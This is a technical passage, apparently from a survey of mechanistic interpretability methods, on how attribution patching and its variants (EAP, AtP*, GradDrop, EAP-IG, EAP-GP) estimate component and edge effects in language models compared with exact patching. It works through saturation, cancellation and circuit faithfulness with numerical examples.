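The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the clean run. It is usually not zero at the corrupted run, because the model's output distribution there differs from the clean one. EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the two prompts, so it can use KL divergence for the same reason, as Hanna and colleagues point out. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this combination as an advantage because researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too. However, KL divergence measures how far the output moves and doesn't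 distinguish a move towards the right answer from a move away from it.

### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the hand-found circuits as the reference. They varied *k*, the number of edges kept, for EAP and the threshold for ACDC. They tried ACDC with both KL divergence and each task's own metric, and drew the same kind of recovery curve as Conmy and colleagues.

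EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI and Greater-Than, ahead of ACDC with either metric, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. The "outperforms" in the title thus refers to the average over three tasks. The number of passes ACDC needs grows roughly quadratically with the number of components. The 2023 preprint stated that the growth is exponential, but the version published in 2024 does not include that claim.

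The table shows how well EAP separates the reference edges from the rest. It gives the standard deviation of the scores for edges inside and outside each reference circuit, in the units of the task's metric.

| Task | Spread inside the circuit | Spread outside | Ratio | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.140 | 0.0083 | 17 | EAP |
| Greater-Than | 0.027 | 0.0022 | 12 | EAP |
| Docstring | 0.805 | 0.213 | 4 | ACDC with KL divergence |

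On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. As expected, edges from name movers mostly had negative scores, since patching them makes the model favour the right answer less, and edges from negative name movers mostly had positive ones. Scores for edges from other groups, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads, were centred near zero. The separation was much weaker on Docstring, consistent with EAP's poorer recovery there.

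These results all measure agreement with circuits that people traced by hand, so they have the problems already described for ACDC. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-traced circuits are imperfect and that no such comparison is possible for behaviours nobody has yet explained.

### How far the estimates were from the measurements

EAP approximates exact patching, so it was odd that it could outperform a method built on exact patching. Syed and colleagues checked whether this was because the approximation was very accurate. They used Docstring because its model has only four attention layers and no MLPs, whereas patching every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly would have taken too much compute for them.

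EAP's estimates matched the exact effects only weakly. In a plot of exact effects against estimates, the best-fitting line explained 27% of the variation (*R*² = 0.27) and had a slope of 0.531. The researchers concluded that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The fitted line does not justify that conclusion. Its slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An *R*² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the exact effects must have been spread about as widely as the estimates. Had Syed and colleagues plotted the estimates against the exact effects instead, the slope would have been about 0.51, and the same reasoning would have suggested that EAP's estimates were half as large as they should be. The low slope mostly reflects scatter. EAP was often wrong on this task, but not necessarily in one direction.

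A few edges had badly inflated scores. Syed and colleagues studied the most extreme one, which runs from the embeddings to the key input of a head in the second layer. They moved the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted and measured the logit difference along the way. It rose steeply at first, but the curve then bent downward, so the complete patch raised it only slightly. EAP had extended the initial slope in a straight line and so predicted a much larger increase.

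The curve 4λ − 3.5λ² is a made-up example of this shape, where λ runs from 0 at the clean value to 1 at the corrupted one. Its slope at λ = 0 is 4, so EAP's score would be 4, but the change at λ = 1 is only 0.5. A curve that bends downwards like this is called concave, and a tangent to it never falls below it.

The other outliers that Syed and colleagues examined behaved similarly, and all of these edges, which had the worst overestimates, started at the embeddings. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, which agrees with Nanda's doubts about embeddings.

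Exact tests can remove such overestimates. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on Docstring and then ran ACDC on the edges EAP kept, trying many combinations of thresholds. This recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend this order for future work. Running EAP first also leaves ACDC with far fewer edges to test. But the comparison was with EAP alone, on the task where ACDC alone had already done better, so the result doesn't show that EAP improves ACDC's accuracy. ACDC also can't recover any edge that EAP discards, and the list of candidates in Khadka's MechRL has the same limitation.

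### Wrong sizes, usable rankings

Estimates of edge effects can be inaccurate and still pick out the right circuit, as long as they place the important edges above the cutoff. Suppose four edges have true effects of 2.0, 1.5, 0.05 and 0.02, and the estimates are 4.1, 0.9, 0.10 and 0.01. The first estimate is about twice the true effect and the second is 40% too small, but both are still far above the others. Most edges in a language model have almost no effect on a given task, so the gap between important and unimportant edges is often wide enough that errors like these don't change which edges are chosen.

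The errors also follow a pattern that leaves much of the ranking intact. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. If every signed score is too high by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same, though the order of their absolute values can change. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so the errors of the other components were fairly small.

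Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used Kendall's τ to compare how AtP and exact patching rank attention heads. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B, so AtP put many pairs in the wrong order. On IOI in GPT-2, AtP still found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects.

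A method whose full edge ranking agrees better with exact patching can still find less faithful circuits. Across six tasks on GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's ranking of all edges agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG's did. But EAP-IG agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits were at least as faithful and often more faithful. The order of thousands of irrelevant edges dominates a measure such as Kendall's τ but barely affects the circuit.

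Attribution patching does not always produce a usable ranking, though. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching across the layers of two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship.

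Kramár and colleagues therefore rank components by the absolute value of their estimates and measure their true effects by exact patching, starting from the top. Each check takes one forward pass per prompt pair. The checks remove overestimated components but help less with underestimated ones. The head that AtP missed in Zhang and Wang's IOI test was the seventh most important by exact patching. Its estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would not have measured it.

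## Saturation and cancellation: when the gradient misses an important component

An important component that attribution patching ranks too low for anyone to check is a false negative. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes.

Saturation occurs when a component feeds into a function that is flat around the clean activation, while the corrupted activation lies outside that flat region. The gradient at the clean activation is close to zero, so the estimated effect is also close to zero, even if the output changes a lot. Cancellation occurs when a component raises the metric along one route through the model and lowers it along another, so its true effect is the small difference between the two. A modest error in estimating either effect can shrink the estimated difference to almost nothing, even if no function is flat.

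Exposing an overrated component takes one exact check, but finding a false negative ranked 50,000th takes 50,000, and the researcher has no sign that it is there. Checking every component is rarely possible. On a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations that could each be patched separately. A correction that raises the scores of underrated components can therefore be worth using even if it inflates some other scores, as long as the list of candidates stays short enough to check.

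### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each token by the dot product of a query and a key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the first is a sigmoid function of the score difference *d*:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose *d* is 6 on the clean prompt, so the head puts 99.8% of its attention on the first token, and patching the query changes *d* to −1. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.729. The gradient estimate is the slope at 6, which is 0.0025, times the change of 7. This gives a drop of 0.017, about 42 times too small. The table compares this patch with three others.

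| *d* before the patch | *d* after the patch | True change in weight | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −0.729 | −0.017 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.245 | −0.235 |
| −1 | 6 | +0.729 | +1.376 |

The estimate is good when both ends lie in the steep part of the curve. The last row reverses the first, as happens when a researcher denoises instead of noising. There the gradient predicts a rise of 1.376, which is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1, but an exact check would catch this kind of error. The dangerous case is a head that attends almost entirely to one token on the clean prompt. Heads with a clear function often do this, so the gradient can be least informative about the queries and keys that matter most.

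According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). The neglected token in the example has a weight of 0.0025, and log(1/0.0025) is about 6, the size of the original gap. The slope at the clean run doesn't measure what happens beyond that point.

Kramár and colleagues saw the pattern in Pythia-12B, the largest of the Pythia models they tested. When they plotted each attention component's true rank against its estimated rank, many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight.

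The gradient with respect to a score can also vanish without saturation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) derives this from the fact that attention weights sum to 1. If *s*_j is the weight on token *j* and *g*_j is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the token's score is

*s*_j Σ_k *s*_k (*g*_j − *g*_k)

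Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a *g* of 2. Raising one token's score takes weight from the other, equally useful token, so the sum is zero even though both weights matter. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, exact patching of one key will also have almost no effect, because the tokens are redundant and recomputing the softmax does not change that.

### Recomputing the attention weights

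The query-key fix lies between exact patching and attribution patching: it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows.

For a query, the procedure takes the corrupted query, combines it with the clean keys and computes the resulting attention weights *w*′. If *w* is the vector of clean weights, the corrected estimate is

effect(query) ≈ (*w*′ − *w*) · ∇_w *m*

where ∇_w *m* is the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. Suppose that in the first row of the table, the metric rises by 3 for each unit of weight on the first token and doesn't depend on the second. Plain attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.05, and the corrected estimate is −2.19. The later layers may still respond in a curve, so −2.19 can be wrong too, but the flat end of the sigmoid no longer hides the effect.

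Keys take more work, because every query at the same position or later reads them. Patching the key at position *t* changes one score for each of those queries, and the estimate adds up the consequences:

effect(key *t*) ≈ Σ_q (*w*′_q − *w*_q) · ∇_{w_q} *m*

Here *w*_q holds the clean weights for query *q*, and *w*′_q holds its weights after the patch to key *t*. Computed naively for a prompt of *T* tokens, this requires *T* weights for each of *T* queries and each of *T* keys, or about *T*³ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce it to *T*² by using a property of the softmax. When one score changes, the other tokens keep their proportions and share whatever weight is left. The new weight on token *t* follows from a sigmoid, and the change in the whole vector is

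*w*′ − *w* = *s* (*e*_t − *w*), with *s* = (*w*′_t − *w*_t) / (1 − *w*_t)

where *e*_t has a 1 at position *t* and zeros elsewhere. For example, let the weights be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let patching the first key lower its weight to 0.2. Then *s* is −0.4 / 0.4 = −1, and the changes are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The second token still has three times the weight of the third, at 0.6 and 0.2. Since a single number *s* describes the whole change, the program never has to build the new vector.

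Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. It leaves the scores of values and head outputs unchanged, because they enter the computation after the softmax.

The activation function of an MLP neuron is also flat in places, which causes a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues avoid much of it by measuring each neuron after this function. Patching a neuron before or after the function has the same true effect if the values correspond, but the gradient estimate is better after the function because it no longer includes a linear approximation of the activation function.

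### Small effects left over from large ones

The other cause of false negatives is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects on the output. The direct effect travels along the residual stream to the logits while all later layers keep their clean outputs, and the indirect effect passes through those layers. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient's estimate of either one can make the estimated total far too small. Suppose the true direct effect is 1.00 and the true indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 11% too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

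An 11% error in the other direction would give 1.00 − 0.801 = 0.199, about twice the true effect, which an exact check would correct. Whether the component disappears from the ranking therefore depends on the size and direction of the errors, which may differ on another prompt pair. In a saturated head, by contrast, the same underestimate can occur on every prompt where the head attends to a single token.

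Averaging absolute scores across prompts can't help here, because the opposing effects occur on the same prompt and the score has already combined them.

To see whether such cases occur in practice, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of a component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. They calculated it for three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which suggests heavy cancellation. The third had a ratio of 0 because it had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

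### How GradDrop works

GradDrop breaks up the sum by removing one layer's contribution at a time. For a model with *L* layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and back-propagate from the metric with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This is the gradient of a model in which the layer's output stays fixed at its clean value, so no effect can pass through it.
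3. Multiply the usual activation differences by this gradient, which gives one estimate for every component.
4. Repeat for each of the other layers.
5. For each component, average the absolute values of its *L* estimates and multiply by *L*/(*L* − 1).

The last factor compensates for the estimate in which GradDrop removes the layer that contains the component. That estimate is always zero because the component then cannot affect anything. If the other *L* − 1 estimates all equal the ordinary one, the rescaling returns the ordinary score.

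Suppose the component with an estimated direct effect of 1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.999 is in a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, dropping the later layer gives 1.00, and dropping any one of the other ten gives 0.001. The average is 1.01 / 12 = 0.084, and the rescaled score is 0.092, compared with 0.001 with no layer dropped.

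This score is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence. In a model with 36 layers, the same component would score only 0.03. GradDrop's score can raise a component in the ranking, but it doesn't accurately measure the component's effect. GradDrop still works well when the indirect effect is spread across more layers. If three later layers each carry a third of it, dropping any one of them gives 0.334, and the final score is again 0.092. But GradDrop can't separate two opposing effects that pass through the same layer, because it removes them together.

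GradDrop averages absolute values, which could in principle lower an important component's rank. The reduction in its score is limited, because most layers matter little to any one component. If only *k* later layers affect a component's estimate, its GradDrop score is at least (*L* − *k* − 1)/(*L* − 1) of its ordinary score, or ten elevenths in the 12-layer example, where *k* = 1. The GradDrop score can also be much larger than the ordinary one, but only if opposing routes largely cancel. This can happen when later layers compensate for a component (the Hydra effect), even if exact patching gives a small total effect.

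GradDrop needs *L* backward passes, regardless of the number of components. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (*L* + 1)/2 passes, because dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients after it. The query-key fix is easy to combine with GradDrop, because the changes in attention weights stay the same and only the gradients differ. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

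### Counting the passes needed to find the top components

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran separate experiments on attention components (the query, key, value and output of each head) and on individual neurons in the MLP layers. They counted the same component at different token positions separately. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token on the clean prompt.

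Three tests each used a single prompt pair. One used an IOI sentence with the names Michael and Jessica. Another used prompts about which country a city is in, pairing Barcelona with Beijing. The third paired two unrelated passages of ordinary text, so that the patch would disturb many things at once. Two more tests averaged over larger sets, one of 120 IOI pairs built from six names and the other of 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun.

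The measure of success was the "cost of verified recall", the total number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then check components exactly, starting with the largest estimated effect, until the *K* components with the largest true effects have all been checked. A perfect ranking would need *K* passes.

This measure penalizes false negatives heavily. Suppose a method ranks nine of the ten most important components in its top 40 and the tenth at 5,000. Finding those nine takes at most 40 checks, but finding all ten takes 5,000. GradDrop requires extra backward passes, but if it moves the tenth component up to rank 200, it saves 4,800 checks. If no important component was ranked far down to begin with, the extra passes save nothing.

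There were four other methods for comparison:

- **Iterative** patching checks single components in random order. With many prompt pairs, it alternates between measuring unchecked components on new pairs and fully checking those that look largest so far.
- **Subsampling** patches random sets of components. The estimate for one component is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't.
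- **Blocks** divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole and then checks the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- **Hierarchical** search nests small groups inside larger ones, so that it can narrow down a large group in stages.

All the methods except iterative patching assume that the effect of patching a set of components is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. Grouping can also hide important components when their effects cancel. If a block contains one component with an effect of +1 and another with an effect of −1, its total effect is zero and both components are ranked last.

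### Which variant found them soonest

Attribution patching clearly beat all four alternatives, and the corrections improved it further. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, the query-key fix produced most of the improvement for attention components. Neurons have no queries or keys, so any gain for them comes from GradDrop, which greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives.

Attribution patching produced few false negatives. When Kramár and colleagues looked for only 90% of the top components, they avoided most of the heavy computation needed to find the ones it had missed. Attribution patching was also only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated passages, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts.

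Averaging over many prompt pairs made GradDrop less useful, because a component whose score vanishes through cancellation on one pair usually has a reasonable score on others, which raises its average. The query-key fix still helped. GradDrop's fixed compute overhead also made AtP\* look worse than the query-key fix alone in a summary of average compute, even on single pairs where it recovered false negatives. The recommendations therefore depend on what the researcher wants to score and on how many prompts.

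| What to score | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the query-key fix |
| Neurons, after the activation function | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Exact patching, or Blocks if that takes too long | Exact patching, or subsampling if that takes too long |

There is less evidence for the last row because the experiments covered only small components. Kramár and colleagues share Nanda's doubts about using gradients for large components.

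The experiments also scored components rather than edges, although an appendix shows how to extend AtP\* to edge attribution patching. This extension keeps the query-key fix and adds a similar one for MLP neurons. It leaves out GradDrop because opposing routes out of a component already appear as separate edges, so there is less cancellation to undo. The query-key fix requires much more computation, because each edge into a query or key needs its own recalculation. In the version suited to short prompts, scoring those edges takes (*T* + 1)/2 times as much computation for a prompt of *T* tokens, or 8 times as much for 15 tokens.

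### Testing for large effects that remain hidden

Neither correction guarantees that the list is complete, so Kramár and colleagues use subsampling a second time to put an upper limit on the effect of anything left unchecked. They set aside the top components (1,024 in their example) and test the rest.

For each remaining component, the test starts from the assumption that its true effect is at least some threshold θ, and asks whether the data contradict this. Let *D* be the component's estimated effect from subsampling, *s*₊ and *s*₋ the standard deviations of the effects for sets with and without it, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ the numbers of such sets. The test statistic, from Welch's *t*-test, is

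*t* = (θ − |*D*|) / √(*s*₊²/*n*₊ + *s*₋²/*n*₋)

A large value means the data are hard to reconcile with a true effect of θ. The component with the weakest evidence against a large effect determines the group's result. The upper limit is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every component at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose a component appears in 300 of 10,000 random sets, its estimated effect is 0.010, and both standard deviations are 0.2. The denominator is 0.0117, and at 99% confidence *t* must be about 2.34. The researcher can rule out an effect above 0.010 + 2.34 × 0.0117, or 0.037. With four times as many sets, the limit falls to 0.024. If no other component has a higher limit, the researcher can decide whether an effect of that size would matter.

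The test still assumes additivity. Each random set contains 1% or 3% of all components, so subsampling measures a component's effect while many other components are also changed. In a simple model with interactions between pairs of components, the estimate is off by the sampling rate times the sum of the component's interactions. With a rate of 1% and interactions that add up to −2, a true effect of 0.05 would look like 0.03. The *t*-test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this usually seemed to hold, but they suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the data, for anyone willing to use more computation.

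In one example, after fairly few samples, the upper limit fell to the size of the largest missed effect. In another, where no large effect was missed, the limit kept falling with more data. The test saves the most computation when there are many prompt pairs, because each random set can use a different pair, while an exact check has to measure every candidate on every pair.

### Are local fixes enough?

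Kramár and colleagues tested whether AtP\* finds the right components, but they did not report how close its estimated effects were to the true ones or how common false positives were. They limited their tests to three prompt pairs and two larger sets, all with Pythia models, partly because they had to patch every component exactly to know the right answer. They also did not compare their top components with circuits traced by hand.

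On IOI, AtP\* looked notably worse when the true effects were measured by denoising instead of noising. Reversing the two prompts changes where the gradient is taken, as in the last row of the sigmoid table, but the AtP\* paper has no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

Zhang and Wang argue that fixes like these are "structurally incomplete", because most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The query-key fix does still use the gradient to approximate those layers, and it applies only to queries and keys. In their IOI test, the head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of seventh was scored on its output, so the fix would not have changed its rank. The benefit of recomputing the softmax also depends on the intervention. When *Whose Effect Is It?* patched whole hidden states with the attention weights frozen, 90% of the effect remained, so little of it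 depended on changes in attention.

Zhang and Wang also tested AtP\* on Pythia-410M, using their own implementation because the original had no public code. It reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but for neurons only from 35.2% to 33.8%. These figures are weak evidence about the original method. Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients for components whose activation moves into a different region, and say it needs a single pass. The original GradDrop drops whole layers and needs many passes. They also measured heads at their outputs, where the original query-key fix has no effect, and neurons before the activation function, which Kramár and colleagues advise against.

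The comparison by Zhang and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B is closer to the intended use. They ranked the neurons in a layer by plain attribution patching or by AtP\*, measured the top 256 exactly and calculated the error that remained over all neurons. The error on IOI was 1.292% with plain attribution patching and 1.286% with AtP\*, while the time per layer rose from 2.6 to 3.5 seconds. The gains on factual questions and verb agreement were about as small. Recovering one or two missed neurons, which is the purpose of GradDrop, would barely change an error summed over 14,336 neurons. But plain attribution patching missed few important neurons on these tasks. In the main experiments, exact checks in the order it gave found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

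## Integrated gradients and modified backward passes

The query-key fix recomputes one operation, the softmax, where gradient-based estimates are often inaccurate. Other methods change the gradient throughout the model and still score every edge at once. Some average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. Others compute it only at the clean prompt but change the backpropagation rules.

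### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Integrated gradients is an older technique for measuring how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output. It averages the slope at several points on a straight line between two inputs, so a flat region at one end no longer decides the result. Hanna and colleagues combined it with edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. With *S* steps, an edge's score is

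score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′_u − *z*_u) · (1/*S*) Σ_k ∇_v *m*(*e*′ + (*k*/*S*)(*e* − *e*′)), for *k* = 1, …, *S*

Here *e* and *e*′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The activation difference is the same as in EAP, and only the gradient changes. The procedure is:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store each sender's output.
2. Make *S* blends of the two prompts' embeddings, position by position. Blend *k* takes the fraction *k*/*S* from the clean prompt, so the last blend is the clean prompt itself.
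3. Run the model on each blend, back-propagate from the metric and store the gradient at each receiver's input. Store the senders' clean outputs during the last run.
4. Average the *S* gradients at each receiver.
5. Take the dot product of each sender's activation difference with the average gradient at every later receiver.

One step gives ordinary EAP. Five steps take six forward passes and five backward passes, however many edges the model has.

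In the earlier sigmoid example, patching a query moved the score difference *d* from 6 to −1. The attention weight fell by 0.729, but the gradient at the clean prompt predicted a fall of only 0.017. If *d* moves evenly between the two values, five steps sample these slopes:

| *d* | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.240 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Multiplying the average slope, 0.082, by the change of 7 gives an estimated fall of 0.577. This is still too small because the steps include the flat clean end but not the steep corrupted end. Sampling the midpoint of each fifth of the line would give 0.737. Using two steps, at 2.5 and 6, would give 0.254.

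Averaging slopes along the path also makes KL divergence usable. In the earlier example, a patch that raised one token's logit by 2 increased the divergence by 0.43, but EAP estimated no change. The slopes at five evenly spaced points along the path are 0.33, 0.27, 0.19, 0.10 and 0, and multiplying their average by 2 gives an estimate of 0.36.

### Blending embeddings or activations

EAP-IG does not converge to the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, because blending the embeddings changes every component at once, while exact patching changes one edge and leaves the rest of the model's input clean. In the earlier example of the product *xy*, suppose both features equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching *x* alone lowers the product by 1, and EAP predicts this exactly because the slope for *x* is the clean value of *y*. EAP-IG averages the slope as *y*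 also shrinks, so it predicts a drop of 0.6 with five steps and approaches 0.5 with more. In the limit, it splits the joint effect of patching both features, a drop of 1, equally between *x* and *y*.

Another method blends a component's own clean and corrupted outputs while keeping the embeddings and all earlier layers clean. This is closer to exact patching, but one run can't cover the whole model because changing an early layer's outputs also changes the inputs to later layers. Samuel Marks and colleagues, who developed this variant in 2024 for circuits made of finer-grained features, therefore handle one set of parallel components at a time. The computation grows with the number of steps multiplied by the depth of the model. GPT-2 Small has 25 such sets (the embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs), so five steps would need about 125 forward passes. Hanna and colleagues found that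 this variant's circuits were about as faithful as those found by blending embeddings.

Blending one head at a time, with everything else fixed, converges on that head's patching effect, but the heads can no longer all be scored at once. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

A shortcut in Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library mixes every component's current output with its corrupted output in the same run. This takes less compute than going layer by layer, but the components interfere with one another. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than this shortcut on every task except IOI.

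### Six tasks on GPT-2 Small

Hanna and colleagues tested whether averaging the gradient leads to better circuits. They scored every edge of GPT-2 Small with EAP, EAP-IG with five steps, and exact patching, on six tasks of 190 to 2,000 examples each. The metric was the logit difference on three tasks and the probability difference on the other three. They also ran EAP-IG and exact patching with KL divergence. Exact patching shows how well EAP and EAP-IG would do without approximation error, although it too scores each edge separately.

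They built each circuit with a greedy search that started with only the logits. At each step, they added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit, along with that edge's sender. This gives every component a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input, so they afterwards removed components left without inputs. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where nothing smaller was faithful, and aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

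| Task | Example prompt | Word changed in the corrupted prompt | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John …, John gave … to | second "John" → "Sally" | Exact patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | The nurse said that | "nurse" → "man" | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG still pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | "1741" → "1701" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
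| Capital–country | Tirana, the capital of | "Tirana" → "Brasilia" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "keys" → "key" | EAP fails completely until 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | diamonds, and other | "diamonds" → "cars" | At 2,000 edges, EAP is halfway; EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

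With the task's own metric, EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. EAP failed on subject–verb agreement because it gave too low a score to one edge the behaviour depends on, from the embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected had no inputs within the circuit, so the clean-up step removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, this left the circuit empty.

On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than either version of exact patching. The researchers warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it left out heads that work against the right answer. On IOI, exact patching had an advantage only with the logit difference, not with KL divergence, so the metric could matter as much as the method.

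They repeated the comparison of EAP and EAP-IG in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Wherever the two methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG did better. They measured faithfulness on only 100 examples per task and left out exact patching because it takes so much compute.

### Why inaccurate scores found better circuits

On GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's estimates had a Pearson correlation with the exact effects above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's. Its average error was usually slightly lower too, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves, so consistently smaller errors do not explain its advantage. Edges with very large effects influence the correlation most, and they are also the most important to include in a small circuit. This fits the earlier result that EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching on roughly the top 50 edges but worse on the full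 ranking.

The number of steps also mattered little as long as there were at least three, which gave similarly high faithfulness on the three tasks tested. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than. The standard advice for integrated gradients is 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest that circuit selection may not need an accurate integral, and that two paired prompts are closer together than, for example, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

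They also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG with five steps beat this simpler method only on subject–verb agreement. In the sigmoid example, the simpler method gives an estimate of 0.697 because it includes the gradient at the steep corrupted end, which EAP-IG leaves out. Much of EAP-IG's improvement may therefore come from using gradients from points other than the clean prompt, rather than from following the line between the prompts closely.

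### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

Many of the steps along a straight line can still fall where the gradient is close to zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge on IOI and found the gradient nearly flat over the first and last fifths of the line. With only five steps, flat stretches that long leave few informative gradients.

EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the clean activation, and each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. The path therefore follows directions in which the output changes, whereas a straight line can cross regions where the output is flat. EAP-GP then averages the gradients at the points along the path and multiplies the average by the usual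 activation difference.

On GPT-2 Small, with 2.5% of the edges kept and five steps for both EAP-IG and EAP-GP, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

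EAP-GP found the most faithful circuits on all six of Hanna and colleagues' tasks. Its lead was large on IOI and hypernymy but only about two points on gender bias. It took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, because building the path requires additional forward and backward passes. EAP-IG would probably not match EAP-GP on IOI even with the same amount of computation, since extra steps barely improved its results in Hanna and colleagues' tests. Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits worse, which its developers attribute partly to unstable gradients near the corrupted end of the path.

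These results support using EAP-GP to choose edges, but there is less reason to treat its scores as estimates of patching effects than there is for EAP-IG's. An integral along a curved path would multiply each gradient by the movement at that step, whereas EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the endpoints. The true change includes flat regions, so avoiding them can inflate the score. If the path in the sigmoid example sampled only −1, 0 and 1, the average slope would be 0.214 and the estimated fall would be 1.50, about twice the true value. The rule for building the path also doesn't guarantee that it ends at the corrupted activation, because every step has length 1 however far away that activation is. The *EAP-GP* experiments measured faithfulness and overlap with hand-found circuits but did not compare individual scores with exact patching.

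### Holding the LayerNorm denominator fixed

Another way to change the gradient is to start only from the clean prompt and alter the backward pass. Back-propagation multiplies the derivatives of the operations it passes through, and a program can replace any of these derivatives without changing the model's output. This is usually done with a stop-gradient, which treats some quantity as a constant and needs no extra passes.

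LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of a patch on this denominator, while a stop-gradient treats the denominator as fixed. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stream was (10, 0) and LayerNorm rescaled it to (1, 0). The next table compares the two rules for three patches.

| Stream after the patch | True input to the component | Ordinary gradient | Denominator held at 10 |
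|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (0.995, 0.100) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| (0, 10) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
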